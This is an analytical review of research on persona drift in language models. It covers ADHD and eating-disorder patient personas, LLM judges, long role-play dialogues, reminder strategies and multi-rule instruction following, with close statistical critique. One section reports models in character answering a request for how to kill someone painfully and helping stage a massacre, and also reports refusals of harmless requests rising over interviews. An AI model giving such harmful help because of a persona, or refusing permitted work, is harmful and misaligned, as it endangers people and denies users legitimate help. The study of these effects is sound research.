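| Gemini 3 Pro | −1.3 | +0.3 |

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues describe Claude as the most stable model with the high-ADHD persona, but in their figures Gemini's score fell slightly less. The seven models rank in the same order for both personas, which would be very unlikely if the differences were noise. Three of the models also served as judges, but this doesn't seem to have helped them, since GPT-5.1 was one of the three and its score fell the most.

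The standard deviation of the high personas' scores grew from 2.5 to 3.9 points over the conversation. The study presents this as the persona becoming less consistent, but going by the published averages for each model, nearly 60% of the added variance comes from the models' scores moving further apart. A developer who uses a single model would therefore see a smaller increase in spread.

The three prompt formats were meant to be equivalent, but the moderate personas rated themselves 12.5 at turn 6 when the prompt used numbers, compared with 18.6 and 19.5 in the two formats that used words. This gap is larger than any drift in the study, and may exist because the numerical version calls the symptoms "mild".

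### The check against psychologists

The main result depends on scores from LLM judges, so the researchers had five psychologists with master's degrees score 20 of the workday accounts without knowing which persona had produced them. The psychologists agreed closely with one another (an intraclass correlation of 0.92), and the LLM judges agreed somewhat less (0.87). The intraclass correlation between the two groups' average scores was 0.95.

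This is reassuring about short texts with a clear persona. However, eight of the 20 accounts came from low personas or from models with no persona, and these are easy to tell from the other 12. That raises the ICC, as the widely spaced personas did in the earlier examples. The ICC of 0.95 also has a 95% confidence interval of 0.57 to 0.99. More importantly, the psychologists never rated a conversation, and the drift appeared only in conversations.

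### How the judging could distort the drift

In the conversations, agreement between the judges (ICC) fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.75 at turn 12 and 0.69 at turn 18. Part of the drop came from the conversations becoming more alike as the high and moderate personas faded, which lowers an ICC even if the judges disagree no more than before. By a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, the variance of the judges' average scores fell from about 63 to about 45. That alone would have lowered the ICC to just under 0.78, so the judges must also have disagreed more.

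Random disagreement between judges would largely cancel out over 400 conversations. A judge that scores more harshly when it has less evidence is a bigger problem, because the lower scores would look like drift. GPT-5.1 may be such a judge. It gave the high personas an average of 16.2 for the workday accounts and 10.0 for the conversations, a difference of 6.2 points. Claude's averages were 22.3 and 19.0, a difference of 3.3. The published scores for each judge are averaged over all three checkpoints, so they don't show whether one judge contributed much more than the others to the decline.

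According to *Stable Personas*, the judges rated all the turns so far, which could hide drift because later scores would also reflect earlier behaviour. If each score were simply the average of the six-turn blocks read so far, the high personas' scores of 17.5, 15.3 and 14.0 at turns 6, 12 and 18 would imply block scores of 17.5, 13.1 and 11.4, a fall of 6.1 points rather than 3.5. But rating the accumulated text could also exaggerate drift, since a judge might overlook a symptom in a long transcript that it would have noticed in a short one.

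The follow-up paper describes a different procedure, in which each judge saw only the latest block. Both papers appear to use the same unscripted workday conversations, because averaging the January scores of the five models common to both gives exactly the follow-up's figures for the high persona (17.7, 15.9 and 14.7). One of the two descriptions must therefore be wrong. The papers also name different versions of some models for identical rows of results, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one and Claude Opus 4.5 in the other. If the judges did see only the latest block, the fall of 3.5 points needs no correction.

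The conversation partner, a model instructed to ask simple, open questions and offer no opinions, could also have distorted the results. A conversation like this can wander from missed deadlines to weekend plans, where the persona has fewer chances to mention forgetting a meeting. The judges would then give a lower score to a persona that hadn't changed. The test could also miss drift that a more demanding user would cause, because a neutral partner never flatters, argues or asks the persona to be more organised.

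The test could hardly have detected drift in the low personas. Their score of 0.1 had no room to fall, and a complete return to the model's ordinary behaviour would have raised it by little more than a point. Their apparent stability is therefore not evidence that mild personas hold better than strong ones.

It is fairer to compare each persona's distance from the model with no persona. That distance shrank from 16.1 to 12.2 points for the high personas and from 11.8 to 9.0 for the moderate ones, a loss of 24% in both cases. So the high personas didn't fade faster proportionally; they lost more points because they started further from the model with no persona. An equal percentage loss would be expected if the system prompt were losing its influence, but also if the judges were becoming less sensitive to symptoms, which is the change in loadings that an invariance test would check for.

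### Scripted and unscripted students

The follow-up, from May 2026, tested whether the personas had faded or had just stopped talking about their symptoms. The personas were students who told a friend about their school day over nine rounds. In the unscripted version, another model played the friend and made up its own questions. In the scripted version, the questions were fixed and covered three situations in which ADHD usually shows: a long lecture, a group project and homework. The situations came in random order, and each took three rounds, with the same two follow-up questions each time.

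| Measure | Unscripted, round 3 | Unscripted, round 9 | Scripted, round 3 | Scripted, round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High persona, self-report | 27.9 | 28.0 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| High persona, judges' score | 16.0 | 12.0 | 18.2 | 18.1 |
| Student with no assigned ADHD level, judges' score | 2.9 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Agreement between judges (ICC) | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The judges' scores fell by 4.0 points in the unscripted conversations and by 0.1 in the scripted ones. Agreement between the judges also declined much less with a script, probably because they always had relevant behaviour to score. Much of the drift in the unscripted conversations may therefore have come from changes of subject.

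*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* attributes the whole 97% reduction to the structure of the conversation. But according to an appendix, the persona prompt in the scripted version had an extra passage telling the student to answer in a way "consistent with your ADHD symptoms". That passage alone could make a persona hold better, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the questions.

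The scripted questions may also have produced symptoms of their own. A student with no assigned ADHD level went from 6.0 to 8.5 over the scripted conversation, perhaps because the friend kept asking about difficulties. The gap between the high persona and this student still shrank by about a fifth, compared with almost 30% in the unscripted version. In the workplace conversations the scripted loss was only about 6%, so the script does seem to help, though by less than 97% in the school setting. (If the extra passage about ADHD symptoms also went to the student with no assigned level, that student was not a true baseline.)

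*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (September 2026), by the same group, tested ways to correct the drift in 1,200 unscripted 14-round conversations with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Four judges scored each two-round block without seeing the earlier ones, which removes the problem of accumulated text. Repeating the full persona prompt during the conversation reduced drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%. In the best method, which reduced drift by 87%, a second model compared the judges' latest scores with their first ones, item by item, and prompted the persona to show more or less of specific symptoms.

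That 87% probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers used the same judges and the same 18 items to generate the corrections and to measure their success. A persona that mentions losing its keys because an instruction told it to will score well on the item about losing things, even if it is no more convincing in other ways. The model trained for consistency did badly in PICon, so gains on one measure may not carry over to another. A separate panel of judges with a different questionnaire would be a better test. Each correction also applied only to the persona's next reply, and the following block contained just two of its replies, so the scores partly reflect how the persona behaves immediately after a reminder.

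### Stable but inaccurate patients

The ADHD studies had no known correct score. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* had a better standard of comparison, because its five personas came from published case reports that gave each real patient's score on an eating disorder questionnaire, which is scored from 0 to 6. Six models played the patients, 50 times each in most conditions.

The models' answers were extremely repeatable. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, all the runs gave the same score, and the personas would have looked excellent in a study that measured only test-retest reliability. But the scores were too high, by an average of 0.7 points for the most accurate model and 1.8 for the least. The mildest patient had actually scored 2.64, while the models' averages for her ranged from 4.08 to 5.37. The models gave nearly every patient close to the maximum score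 for worry about weight and body shape, as if all eating disorders involved it to the same degree. Four of the models scored near zero when they played a healthy person, so they were able to give low scores.

The high scores also make drift harder to interpret. Self-reports rose by only 0.08 to 0.22 points overall during the conversations, mostly on the items about restricting food. But the items about weight and shape already averaged over 5 out of 6, so they had little room to rise. The disorder as a whole could have become more severe without the scores rising much.

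Here the judges and the personas gave nearly the same average scores, 5.15 and 5.20. The conversations kept returning to eating, which gave the judges plenty of evidence, much as in the scripted school conversations. The judges agreed poorly with each other, with ICCs between 0.14 and 0.43, probably in part because the patients were so alike. Gemini also scored the same transcripts 0.43 points higher than GPT-5.4 did, a difference larger than any of the drift.

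### Whether questionnaires predict behaviour

A questionnaire that misses some drift could still be useful if its scores generally correlated with behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested for this correlation without using personas. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, then set them ordinary tasks that might reveal the same attitudes. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to a new city, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

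The questionnaires seemed to work fairly well. Most models were about as consistent as people when the wording changed, but reversing the order of the answer options made answers much less consistent. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test after the reversal. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, as people do, with a correlation of 0.47.

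But the scores did not predict the models' behaviour. For sexism and racism, the correlation between score and behaviour was negative, so the models that looked least prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to behave with the most prejudice. For the moral values, the correlations were negative or weakly positive. Only 16 models completed the tasks, and with so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be clearly different from zero. The weaker correlations are therefore compatible with no relationship, or with a modest one in either direction.

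The behavioural tests have problems too. Jung and colleagues scored the letters by counting words from lists, and treated greater use of "communal" words, such as "warm" and "caring", for women as stereotyping. Their list of communal words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so a letter about Kelly that says "her work" and "her talent" counts as more communal than an identical letter about Joseph. Random variation is less of a concern, since the letter measure has a reliability of about 0.83 across runs, calculated from the published scores, but the measure could be picking up pronouns as well as sexism.

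Differences in knowledge might explain the result on housing. To send Black users to poorer neighbourhoods, a model has to know which neighbourhoods are poor. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, treated Black and white users almost identically, and the gap generally grew with model size. Larger models may also be better at recognising the acceptable answer to a question about racism. They would then score lower on the racism questionnaire but discriminate more, even if all the models had the same attitudes, in whatever sense they have them. Whatever the explanation, a company choosing a model could not rely on a low racism score to ensure fair recommendations.

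Comparing models with one another doesn't show whether a change in one persona's score goes with a change in its behaviour, which is the question for drift. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) tests this more directly. It put 100 personas through 11 life events on eight models, and measured both their scores on a standard personality questionnaire and their decisions in various scenarios. The correlation between changes in scores and changes in decisions ranged from 0.003 to 0.105. When both changed, they went in the same direction between 48% and 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

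Measurement error lowers correlations between changes, but it probably doesn't fully explain why these are so low. If both kinds of change had a reliability of only 0.5, the highest correlation would rise to 0.105/0.5, or 0.21, after correcting for measurement error. Changes in the questionnaire answers would then account for about 4% of the variation in how decisions changed. These personas changed because of an event rather than a long conversation, so the figure may not apply to drift, but it gives no reason to use a questionnaire instead of observing what the persona does.

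Testing traits that show up in ordinary chat could narrow the gap between self-reports and behaviour. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) proposes correlating a persona's description of itself with two measures of its behaviour on six such traits, including assertiveness and respectfulness. A concierge persona can show courtesy in any reply, but a student persona can show forgetfulness only when there is something to forget. A study of drift would also have to compare average scores, because the correlation across six traits stays the same if all six scores fall by the same amount.

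## Role-play over a hundred rounds: Persistent Personas

The ADHD conversations lasted at most 14 rounds, and in most of them another model improvised the partner's side. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) tested personas over 102 rounds and replaced the partner with a fixed list of user messages. Its dialogues are longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations. Over the 102 rounds, the models came to behave more as they do without a persona. This happened sooner when the user asked for help with ordinary tasks than when the user asked about the character.

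### One dialogue, cut at ten points

The study tested seven models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a small and a larger model from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron families (4 to 49 billion parameters). A system prompt assigned the model one of eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, the computer HAL 9000 or the office manager Michael Scott. A ninth condition, the baseline, had no persona.

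The dialogues were either interviews or tasks. In the interviews, the user asked the character about its childhood, fears or favourite food. The task dialogues used requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as a recipe for shortbread or a four-day trip to Lyon. Each model went through each kind of dialogue twice for every character, with the messages in a different order each time.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues then used a method they call dialogue conditioning. They cut the saved transcript of each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, giving histories of 0, 11, 22, 34 and so on up to 102 rounds. They put each history in front of every test question and scored the answer. For example, Lestat might get "How can I kill my neighbor?" first with no history and then after 11 rounds. As in Li and colleagues' self-chat test, the answers never became part of the dialogue.

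The method saves a great deal of computing. Each character had about 1,290 test questions. If every question needed its own 102-round conversation, the model would have to write over 131,000 conversation replies, but with dialogue conditioning it writes 102. The test answers, about 12,900 per dialogue, take the same amount of computing either way.

The drawback is that one transcript stands in for all the conversations a character might have had. If Lestat happens to call himself a language model in round 9, that lapse is in the history for all 1,290 questions at each of the nine later cuts. Only more dialogues can correct for this, not more test questions. The result for a single character on a single model rests on just two dialogues of each type, while averages over all characters and models rest on 112, which is a reasonable number.

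All the dialogues of one type also share the same 102 messages. Some of the task messages, such as "Who made you?", "What can you do?" and "What data can you access?", can prompt the model to answer as an AI instead of as the persona. A user of a real tutoring or travel chatbot would be unlikely to ask a hundred unrelated questions in a row.

### What changed over the dialogues

Luz de Araujo and colleagues published most of their results as charts, so the table gives the direction of each change and, where the charts allow, an approximate range. An open judge model, Atla Selene Mini, scored everything except IFBench, which tests precise rules that a program can check, such as using four different conjunctions. A "win" means the judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. The last column compares the judge's ratings with those of one of the researchers, who rated 50 answers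 of each kind.

| Measure | Interviews | Task dialogues | Judge against human rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying in character, knowledge and style (1 to 5) | Clearly lower only in the final rounds | Lower from round 7 onwards | 94% within one point |
| Error in Big Five traits | Rises | Rises | 88% within one point |
| Wins on questions about the character (about 80–95%) | Fall | Fall | Kappa 0.44 |
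| Wins on general instructions (about 65–75%) | Rise to the baseline | Rise, then fall | Kappa 0.12 |
| IFBench accuracy (about 23–27%) | No trend | Falls | Not needed |
| Refusals of unsafe requests (about 60–90%) | Rise | Rise | Kappa 0.96 |
| Refusals of safe requests (about 10–30%) | Rise | Fall | Kappa 0.96 |

The study gives an overall kappa of 0.65, but agreement between the judge and the researcher varied widely by task. It was almost perfect on refusals. On general instructions they agreed 58% of the time, and the kappa of 0.12 implies that chance alone would produce about 52% agreement. With 50 answers the standard error is 7 points, so the judge may have done no better than chance. Luz de Araujo and colleagues attribute the low agreement to pairs of answers that were often equally good. Random verdicts would pull the win rate towards 50% and make real changes look smaller, but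 they wouldn't create a trend.

The judge's prompt includes only one question and one reply, not the earlier conversation. This is an advantage over the ADHD studies because a longer transcript can't by itself make the judge score more harshly.

The first row of the table is weaker evidence than the others because its scores come from replies within the dialogue, where round 7 and round 70 involve different questions, asked in only two orders. The other rows compare answers to the same questions after different dialogue histories.

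*Persistent Personas* generated all answers at temperature 0, so it can't show how much two conversations with the same messages would differ at an ordinary temperature. They could differ a lot. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), the share of distinct outputs among repeated runs reached 100% at temperature 0.7 and was as low as 9% at temperature 0.

The longest dialogues had between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, well within every model's context window, so a full context window does not explain the decline. Larger models lost less of their persona, although even the largest lost some.

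### Back towards the baseline

When a persona score falls, the model could be turning into a different character or becoming incoherent. The score alone doesn't show which, but the baseline condition makes it possible to check.

Over the rounds, the characters' Big Five trait scores moved away from their known profiles and closer to the baseline, which is the same model with no persona. This assumes that the scores mean the same thing early and late, which the study did not test. On the charts, the average gap between persona and baseline stays between roughly a quarter and a third of the scale, so most of it remained after a hundred rounds.

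The wording of the answers gives better evidence. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used a program to find groups of words that distinguish persona answers from baseline answers. At round 0, words like "Magnificent" distinguished Gemini's answers as Gaston, the conceited hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, from its baseline answers, which used phrases like "As an AI". As the dialogues went on, the persona patterns became rarer and the baseline patterns more common.

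Some of that would happen without any drift. The program picked the patterns because they separated the two groups well at round 0, and anything picked for being extreme tends to look less extreme when measured again. But the researchers also ran a new search on the final round, which avoids this problem, and it found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns (95% confidence interval 37% to 46%), so the persona and baseline answers had in fact become harder to tell apart.

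Personas and the baseline can also converge because the baseline gets worse, as happened on IFBench in the task dialogues. A long run of unrelated tasks seems to hurt a model's precision whether or not it has a persona. Without a baseline, researchers would have attributed this loss to the persona.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that task dialogues do more damage because task instructions pull the model away from its character. The difference remains when they compare dialogues with equal numbers of tokens. Interviews may also do less damage because their questions keep restoring the persona. A question such as "Where did you grow up?" is close to a reminder, and it leaves another in-character answer in the context window for the model to copy. The study had no neutral control prefix, so it can't separate the two explanations. Under either one, it makes sense for a developer to test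 a persona on the kind of conversation it will have. A tutor told to ask questions instead of giving answers will spend its time on tasks, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that it may start giving the answers.

Persistent Personas proposes that personas end up at the baseline because the growing conversation dilutes the persona prompt until the model's trained habits dominate. Ko and Geiping discuss a related idea, that the helpful assistant is itself a character, loosely defined but heavily reinforced in training, and that a model by default settles into whatever training reinforced most.

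Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, looked for the same pattern in manners of speaking. They replayed 100 scripts of 100 user messages to three models, each tested with a sarcastic persona, a cold and impersonal persona, and no persona, and collected 90,000 replies. They too describe regression to the default. They see it as a limit on users' control, since someone asking about a diagnosis may have good reasons to want a less effusive chatbot. But their models received only part of the conversation history, through a sliding window, so their hundred rounds are not comparable with a hundred rounds kept in full.

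### When a safer model is a worse actor

Refusals of unsafe requests rose in both kinds of dialogue, which looks like good news when taken alone. With no prior dialogue, Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered with some relish when asked how to kill someone painfully. After 102 rounds of interview, it refused outright.

But the baseline model refused such requests from the start, so as a persona fades, the model will refuse more often even if no one has made it safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline refuses 90% of unsafe requests and the vampire persona refuses 70%. If the model late in the conversation answers half the time as the vampire and half the time as the ordinary assistant, it will refuse 80%. A developer who tracked only refusals would see a ten-point improvement in safety and miss that the model had dropped the persona in half its answers.

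Reversion explains only part of the change. In the interviews, the refusal rate for unsafe requests sometimes rose above the baseline's, and refusals of harmless requests rose as well. Gemma, playing a witch named Mary Sibley, helped to stage a massacre for a TV show at round 0 and refused at round 102. In the task dialogues, refusals of harmless requests fell. A model that was only returning to its default should not refuse more often than the baseline, so the content of the interviews must have had some effect too. A refusal can also be in character, as when Gemini, playing the teenager Juno MacGuff, was asked for Minnie Mouse's address and replied that she was not "some Disney character's personal assistant".

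### Does drift accumulate or level off?

If a persona reverts to the baseline, its drift stops once nothing of the persona is left. *Drift No More?* makes the more hopeful claim that drift settles at a stable level and that reminders can lower that level.

It measures drift as a distance from a reference model, GPT-4.1, which receives the user's original goal and the same conversation as the model under test. At each turn it compares the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

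D = sum over tokens of q × log(q / p)

Here q is the tested model's probability for a token and p is the reference model's. If the tested model gives "Dear" a 90% chance of being the first word and "Hi" 10%, and GPT-4.1 gives each 50%, D is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2, or about 0.37. D is 0 if the two models assign the same probabilities.

The paper describes the change from one turn to the next as

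D(next turn) = D + g(D) + noise − effect of reminders

where g is a systematic push that depends on the current distance. If g pushes D down when it is high and up when it is low, D will hover around an equilibrium. To check this, the researchers fitted a straight line, change = a + b × D, and took a negative slope b as the sign of a restoring force. The equilibrium is the point where the expected change is zero, −a/b.

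| Model | Slope, no reminders | Equilibrium, no reminders | Slope, reminders | Equilibrium, reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | 1.8 | −1.25 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | 14.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | 20.4 | −2.44 | 17.6 |

These figures appear to come from an eight-turn rewriting task. The model had to keep to three bullet points in a formal tone while the user asked for something chattier.

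The slopes don't establish a restoring force, because random noise alone can produce a negative slope. If D were a fixed number plus fresh random noise each turn, the value after an unusually high one would probably be lower, since the noise wouldn't repeat. The expected slope would be exactly −1, and four of the six fitted slopes are within 0.25 of that.

Steady growth can also pass the test. Suppose D rises by 0.5 every turn without limit, with noise of standard deviation 4, about the size of the residuals reported for the 70B model. Over seven turns, the growth contributes a variance of 0.5² × 4 = 1 and the noise contributes 16, so the expected slope is about −16/17, or −0.94. This slope looks like a strong restoring force, although D has no equilibrium.

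With so few turns, no method could do much better. Seven pairs of values can produce the published rank correlations, and eight turns would give seven pairs, so each line was apparently fitted to seven points. The slope of −2.44 contradicts the equilibrium it is supposed to support. In this model, each turn multiplies a deviation by 1 + b, here −1.44, so D would alternate between sides of the equilibrium and move further from it each turn.

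The evidence for reminders is also mixed. The 70B model's fitted equilibrium was higher with reminders, though the paper describes the shift as consistently downward. In the more realistic test, where the models played customers of an airline or a shop, reminders at turns 4 and 7 cut the average KL divergence by 6% to 12%. Scores from an LLM judge rose more, from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. A separate table gives much smaller divergences for the same comparison (0.42 instead of 5.8 for Llama 3.1 8B), and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

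*AMEL* (2026), which tested how earlier verdicts affect a model's next one, provides better evidence for levelling off. It placed between 5 and 50 earlier evaluations before a test item, 90% of them with the same answer, and used an even mix of answers as a control. The bias was about as large after 5 evaluations as after 50. This is consistent with the equilibrium account, as the paper says, but equally consistent with an effect that reaches full size almost immediately. The paper also tested verdicts, which are very different from personas.

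Luz de Araujo and colleagues took ten measurements across 102 rounds, which is a much better basis for the question. They compared each point with round 0 but did not test the shape of the curve.

### What a distance can show

The KL divergence, D, could also stay flat because both models drift in the same way. GPT-4.1 receives the same conversation as the model under test, so a chatty user could loosen both models' tone equally and leave D unchanged. Much of D is present from the first turn, because Llama and GPT-4.1 already respond differently.

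Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a system for generating conversations between a client persona and a second model, compare a persona with its own earlier answers instead. They ask it three questions before the conversation and again at set points, including "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" Drift is one minus the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the early and late answers:

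drift = 1 − cos(early answer, late answer)

The score is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and can in theory reach 2. Computing it requires no judge or rubric.

But this distance doesn't show whether the persona has moved toward the baseline or away from it. If the persona's first answer is an arrow pointing north and the baseline's answer is an arrow pointing 60° east of north, then a late answer 30° east of north and one 30° west of north both have a drift of 0.13. The first is halfway to the baseline, while the second has moved away from it and may be an exaggerated version of the character. To tell them apart, a researcher also has to measure each late answer's distance to the baseline, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did with personality traits.

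Noise is a more serious problem for a distance than for an ordinary score. Errors in a rubric score go up as often as down, so they largely cancel in an average, but errors in a distance nearly always increase it. The drift score equals half the squared distance between the two arrows when both have length one, so if each answer varies at random around its typical content, the variation in both answers adds to the average. If two answers to the same question at the same point typically differ by 0.08, a persona that hasn't changed will show a "drift" of 0.08, and the drift will seem to grow if its answers merely become more varied over the conversation. Luo and Laban asked the questions at temperature 0, which removes most of the sampling noise, but even an irrelevant conversation can change the phrasing of an answer, and a control prefix would show by how much.

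The questions also have to be independent of the conversation, as Luo and Laban acknowledge. But one of their questions is "What values or principles guide how you make decisions in this situation?", and the situation changes as the client talks through a problem, so a client who has had good advice should answer differently.

Luo and Laban's main experiment shows that distance-based drift scores can change little even when behaviour changes a lot. Models that talk to each other usually share one transcript, and its labels can make a model mistake its partner's lines for its own. Luo and Laban relabelled the history for each speaker as "self" and "partner". With two copies of GPT-4o-mini, this lowered the drift scores by only 0.02 to 0.04, but human raters found that the share of conversations in which a speaker slipped into its partner's role fell from 82% to zero. With copies of DeepSeek-V3.2,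 that share fell from 41% to zero, while one of the three drift scores didn't reliably change. So some of the role loss in conversations between models probably comes from how researchers label the transcript, a problem that fixed user messages avoid.

LLM judges could not replace the human raters. Across the nine model pairings, the judge still reported role loss in 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, in which the human raters found none.

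### When to remind a model, and of what

Reminders slow drift, and *Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested whether their timing or their content matters more. The researchers split the 1,200 student conversations described earlier evenly among six conditions. The judges scored ADHD symptoms from 0 to 54 at seven checkpoints, two rounds apart. Some conversations got a reminder after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6. Others got one whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its first value.

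| What the model received | First score | Last score | Fall per checkpoint, from checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5 | 7.6 | 2.39 |
| Two-sentence reminder, fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 1.86 |
| Two-sentence reminder, when drifting | 26.6 | 10.6 | 1.74 |
| Full persona prompt, fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 1.56 |
| Full persona prompt, when drifting | 26.2 | 12.9 | 1.47 |
| Corrections of specific symptoms, when drifting | 26.6 | 18.9 | 0.32 |

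Timing made no clear difference. The two schedules differed by 0.11 points per checkpoint (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.29). Repeating the full persona beat the short reminder by 0.28 points per checkpoint (0.10 to 0.46).

The comparison was a weak test of timing, though. Without reminders, the published figures imply a fall of about 8 points between the first two checkpoints, nearly twice the drop needed to trigger a reminder. Most conversations therefore set off the trigger almost every time, with a median of four or five reminders out of a possible five. In practice, the "adaptive" schedule just gave reminders more often, and a threshold that was crossed only occasionally might do better or worse.

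The 87% reduction from specific corrections also leaves out that early fall, because it is measured only from checkpoint 2, when reminders could begin to work. From the first checkpoint to the last, scores fell by 7.7 points with the corrections and by 19.9 without them, so the corrections made the fall 61% smaller. The full persona prompt made it about a third smaller, and the short reminder a fifth.

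The reminders' effect wore off quickly. When reminders repeated the full persona at fixed times, scores rose by 0.8 points on average across intervals that contained a reminder and fell by 5.2 across those that didn't, though the second figure includes the steep early fall. The effect might last longer if each reminder stayed in the conversation instead of being removed after the next reply, but *Persistent Personas* didn't test this.

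Without reminders, the personas were still losing symptoms when the conversations ended at round 14, although more slowly than at first. The paper says this doesn't contradict the equilibrium account, partly because a customer's requests keep restating the goal, while a friend's questions about school never restate the persona. The decline would have to flatten eventually because the scale stops at zero. The experiment didn't include simulated students with no assigned ADHD level, so it can't show how much of the remaining 7.6 points came from the persona and how much any simulated student would have scored.

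## Explicit rules over dozens of turns: SEQUOR

Explicit rules should give a cleaner measure of drift than personas do, because checking whether a reply contains a pronoun takes less interpretation than deciding whether it still sounds like a vampire. But when a test involves several rules, the way researchers combine the results can make the overall score fall even if the model follows each rule as well as before.

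### Fifty rounds with rules from real chats

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested rules that people had given to chatbots. They used a language model to search a million conversations from 2023 for instructions about the form or style of a reply, such as "Don't use any pronouns" or "Talk in 3rd person". They kept a rule only if it made sense for most tasks, if models usually broke it when nobody had asked for it, and if three LLM judges mostly agreed on whether an answer followed it. This left 1,446 rules. Because models break these rules by default, a model that slips back into its normal style will usually fail. Some rules, such as speaking in a Shakespearean style, are close to personas.

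A model wrote the user's side in advance, as 50 questions for each of 200 invented people going about their day. No question depends on an earlier answer, so every model under test gets the same messages. The rules arrive in those messages, not in a system prompt. There are five regimes:

| Regime | Rules the user gives |
|---|---|
| Single | One rule at the start, for all 50 rounds |
| Tuples | Three rules at the start, for all 50 rounds |
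| Replace | One rule at a time, with a new one every 5 or 10 rounds |
| Add | One rule at the start, then a second and a third, 5 or 10 rounds apart |
| Everything | Up to three rules at a time, added or replaced at random intervals |

Replace and Add each have two speeds, so there are seven sets of 200 conversations. (A "turn" in SEQUOR is one user message and the reply, called a round here.) An LLM judge, GPT-oss-120B, checked each reply against one rule at a time. A round counted as a success only if the reply followed every rule in force. The judge did not check whether the reply answered the question.

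The next table gives the change in accuracy from round 1 to round 50, in percentage points. For Replace and Add, it covers the versions with a change every 10 rounds.

| Model | Single | Tuples | Replace | Add | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −10.5 | −24.4 | −11.5 | −40.0 | −9.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | −16.0 | −33.0 | −7.5 | −50.0 | −13.0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | −35.5 | −41.5 | −45.5 | −59.5 | −41.0 |
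| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.0 | −44.5 | −18.0 | −72.0 | −22.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | −15.0 | −30.5 | −21.5 | −65.5 | −27.0 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | −4.5 | −16.5 | −9.3 | −40.5 | −16.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −40.0 | −54.5 | −19.0 | −78.5 | −30.5 |
| GPT-oss 20B | −34.5 | −23.5 | −35.5 | −67.5 | −32.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −34.0 | −54.0 | −14.5 | −81.0 | −27.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | −12.5 | −28.5 | −23.0 | −71.5 | −34.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −54.5 | −62.0 | −44.5 | −93.5 | −48.0 |
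| Average | −26.1 | −37.5 | −22.7 | −65.4 | −27.2 |

With 200 conversations, the difference between two rounds has a standard error of at most about 5 points. Most of these falls are much too large to be chance, though GLM's 4.5-point fall under Single could be. Ten of the eleven models are open and the other is one of Google's cheaper models, so the figures may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

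The judge makes mistakes, but they probably don't cause the decline. When tested on answers that other models had written to follow or break a rule, it failed 11.5% of those meant to follow the rule and passed 0.7% of those meant to break it. If those rates stay the same throughout a conversation, they make every measured change about an eighth smaller than the real one. The judge may wrongly fail fewer than 11.5% of good answers. Gemma 3 4B fell 93.5 points under Add, so it must have scored at least 93.5% in round 1, but at that error rate even a perfect model would score only about 88%. Perhaps some of the answers meant to follow a rule didn't, and the judge was right to fail them.

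### The age of the rule

The Replace regime helps separate the effect of the conversation's length from the effect of the rule's age. Each time a new rule replaced the old one, average accuracy returned to about its round 1 level, even at round 41. So forty rounds of chat don't stop a model from following a rule it has just received. The recovery also makes it unlikely that accuracy falls because the later questions are harder.

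Earlier rounds still have some effect, because accuracy often fell faster after a rule was replaced than it had at the start. In the 10-round version, the last rule arrives at round 41, so the average fall of 22.7 points by round 50 took nine rounds. Under Single, a fall of 26.1 points took 49 rounds. One possible reason is that by round 41 the context window holds forty replies written under other rules, which the model may copy. For example, a model that has just written in Russian for ten rounds has ten Russian replies in its context.

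### When every rule has to hold

Suppose a model keeps each rule 95% of the time, and that breaking one rule makes it no more likely to break another. The chance that a reply keeps all n rules is then

0.95^n

which is 95% for one rule, 77% for five and 60% for ten. A test that began with one rule and ended with ten would report a fall of 35 points in a model that hadn't changed.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested this multiplication in *When Instructions Multiply*. They gave six models writing tasks with one to ten rules, all in a single message, and checked the answers with a program. Multiplying the success rates of the rules given alone produced a prediction for ten rules that was wrong by 34 points on average. Using each rule's success rate in the presence of the other nine reduced the error to 2 points. Multiplying therefore works well with the second set of rates, but each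 rule gets harder to follow when others are added, even within a single message. In a similar test on code, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only rule and 20% of the time when there were five others.

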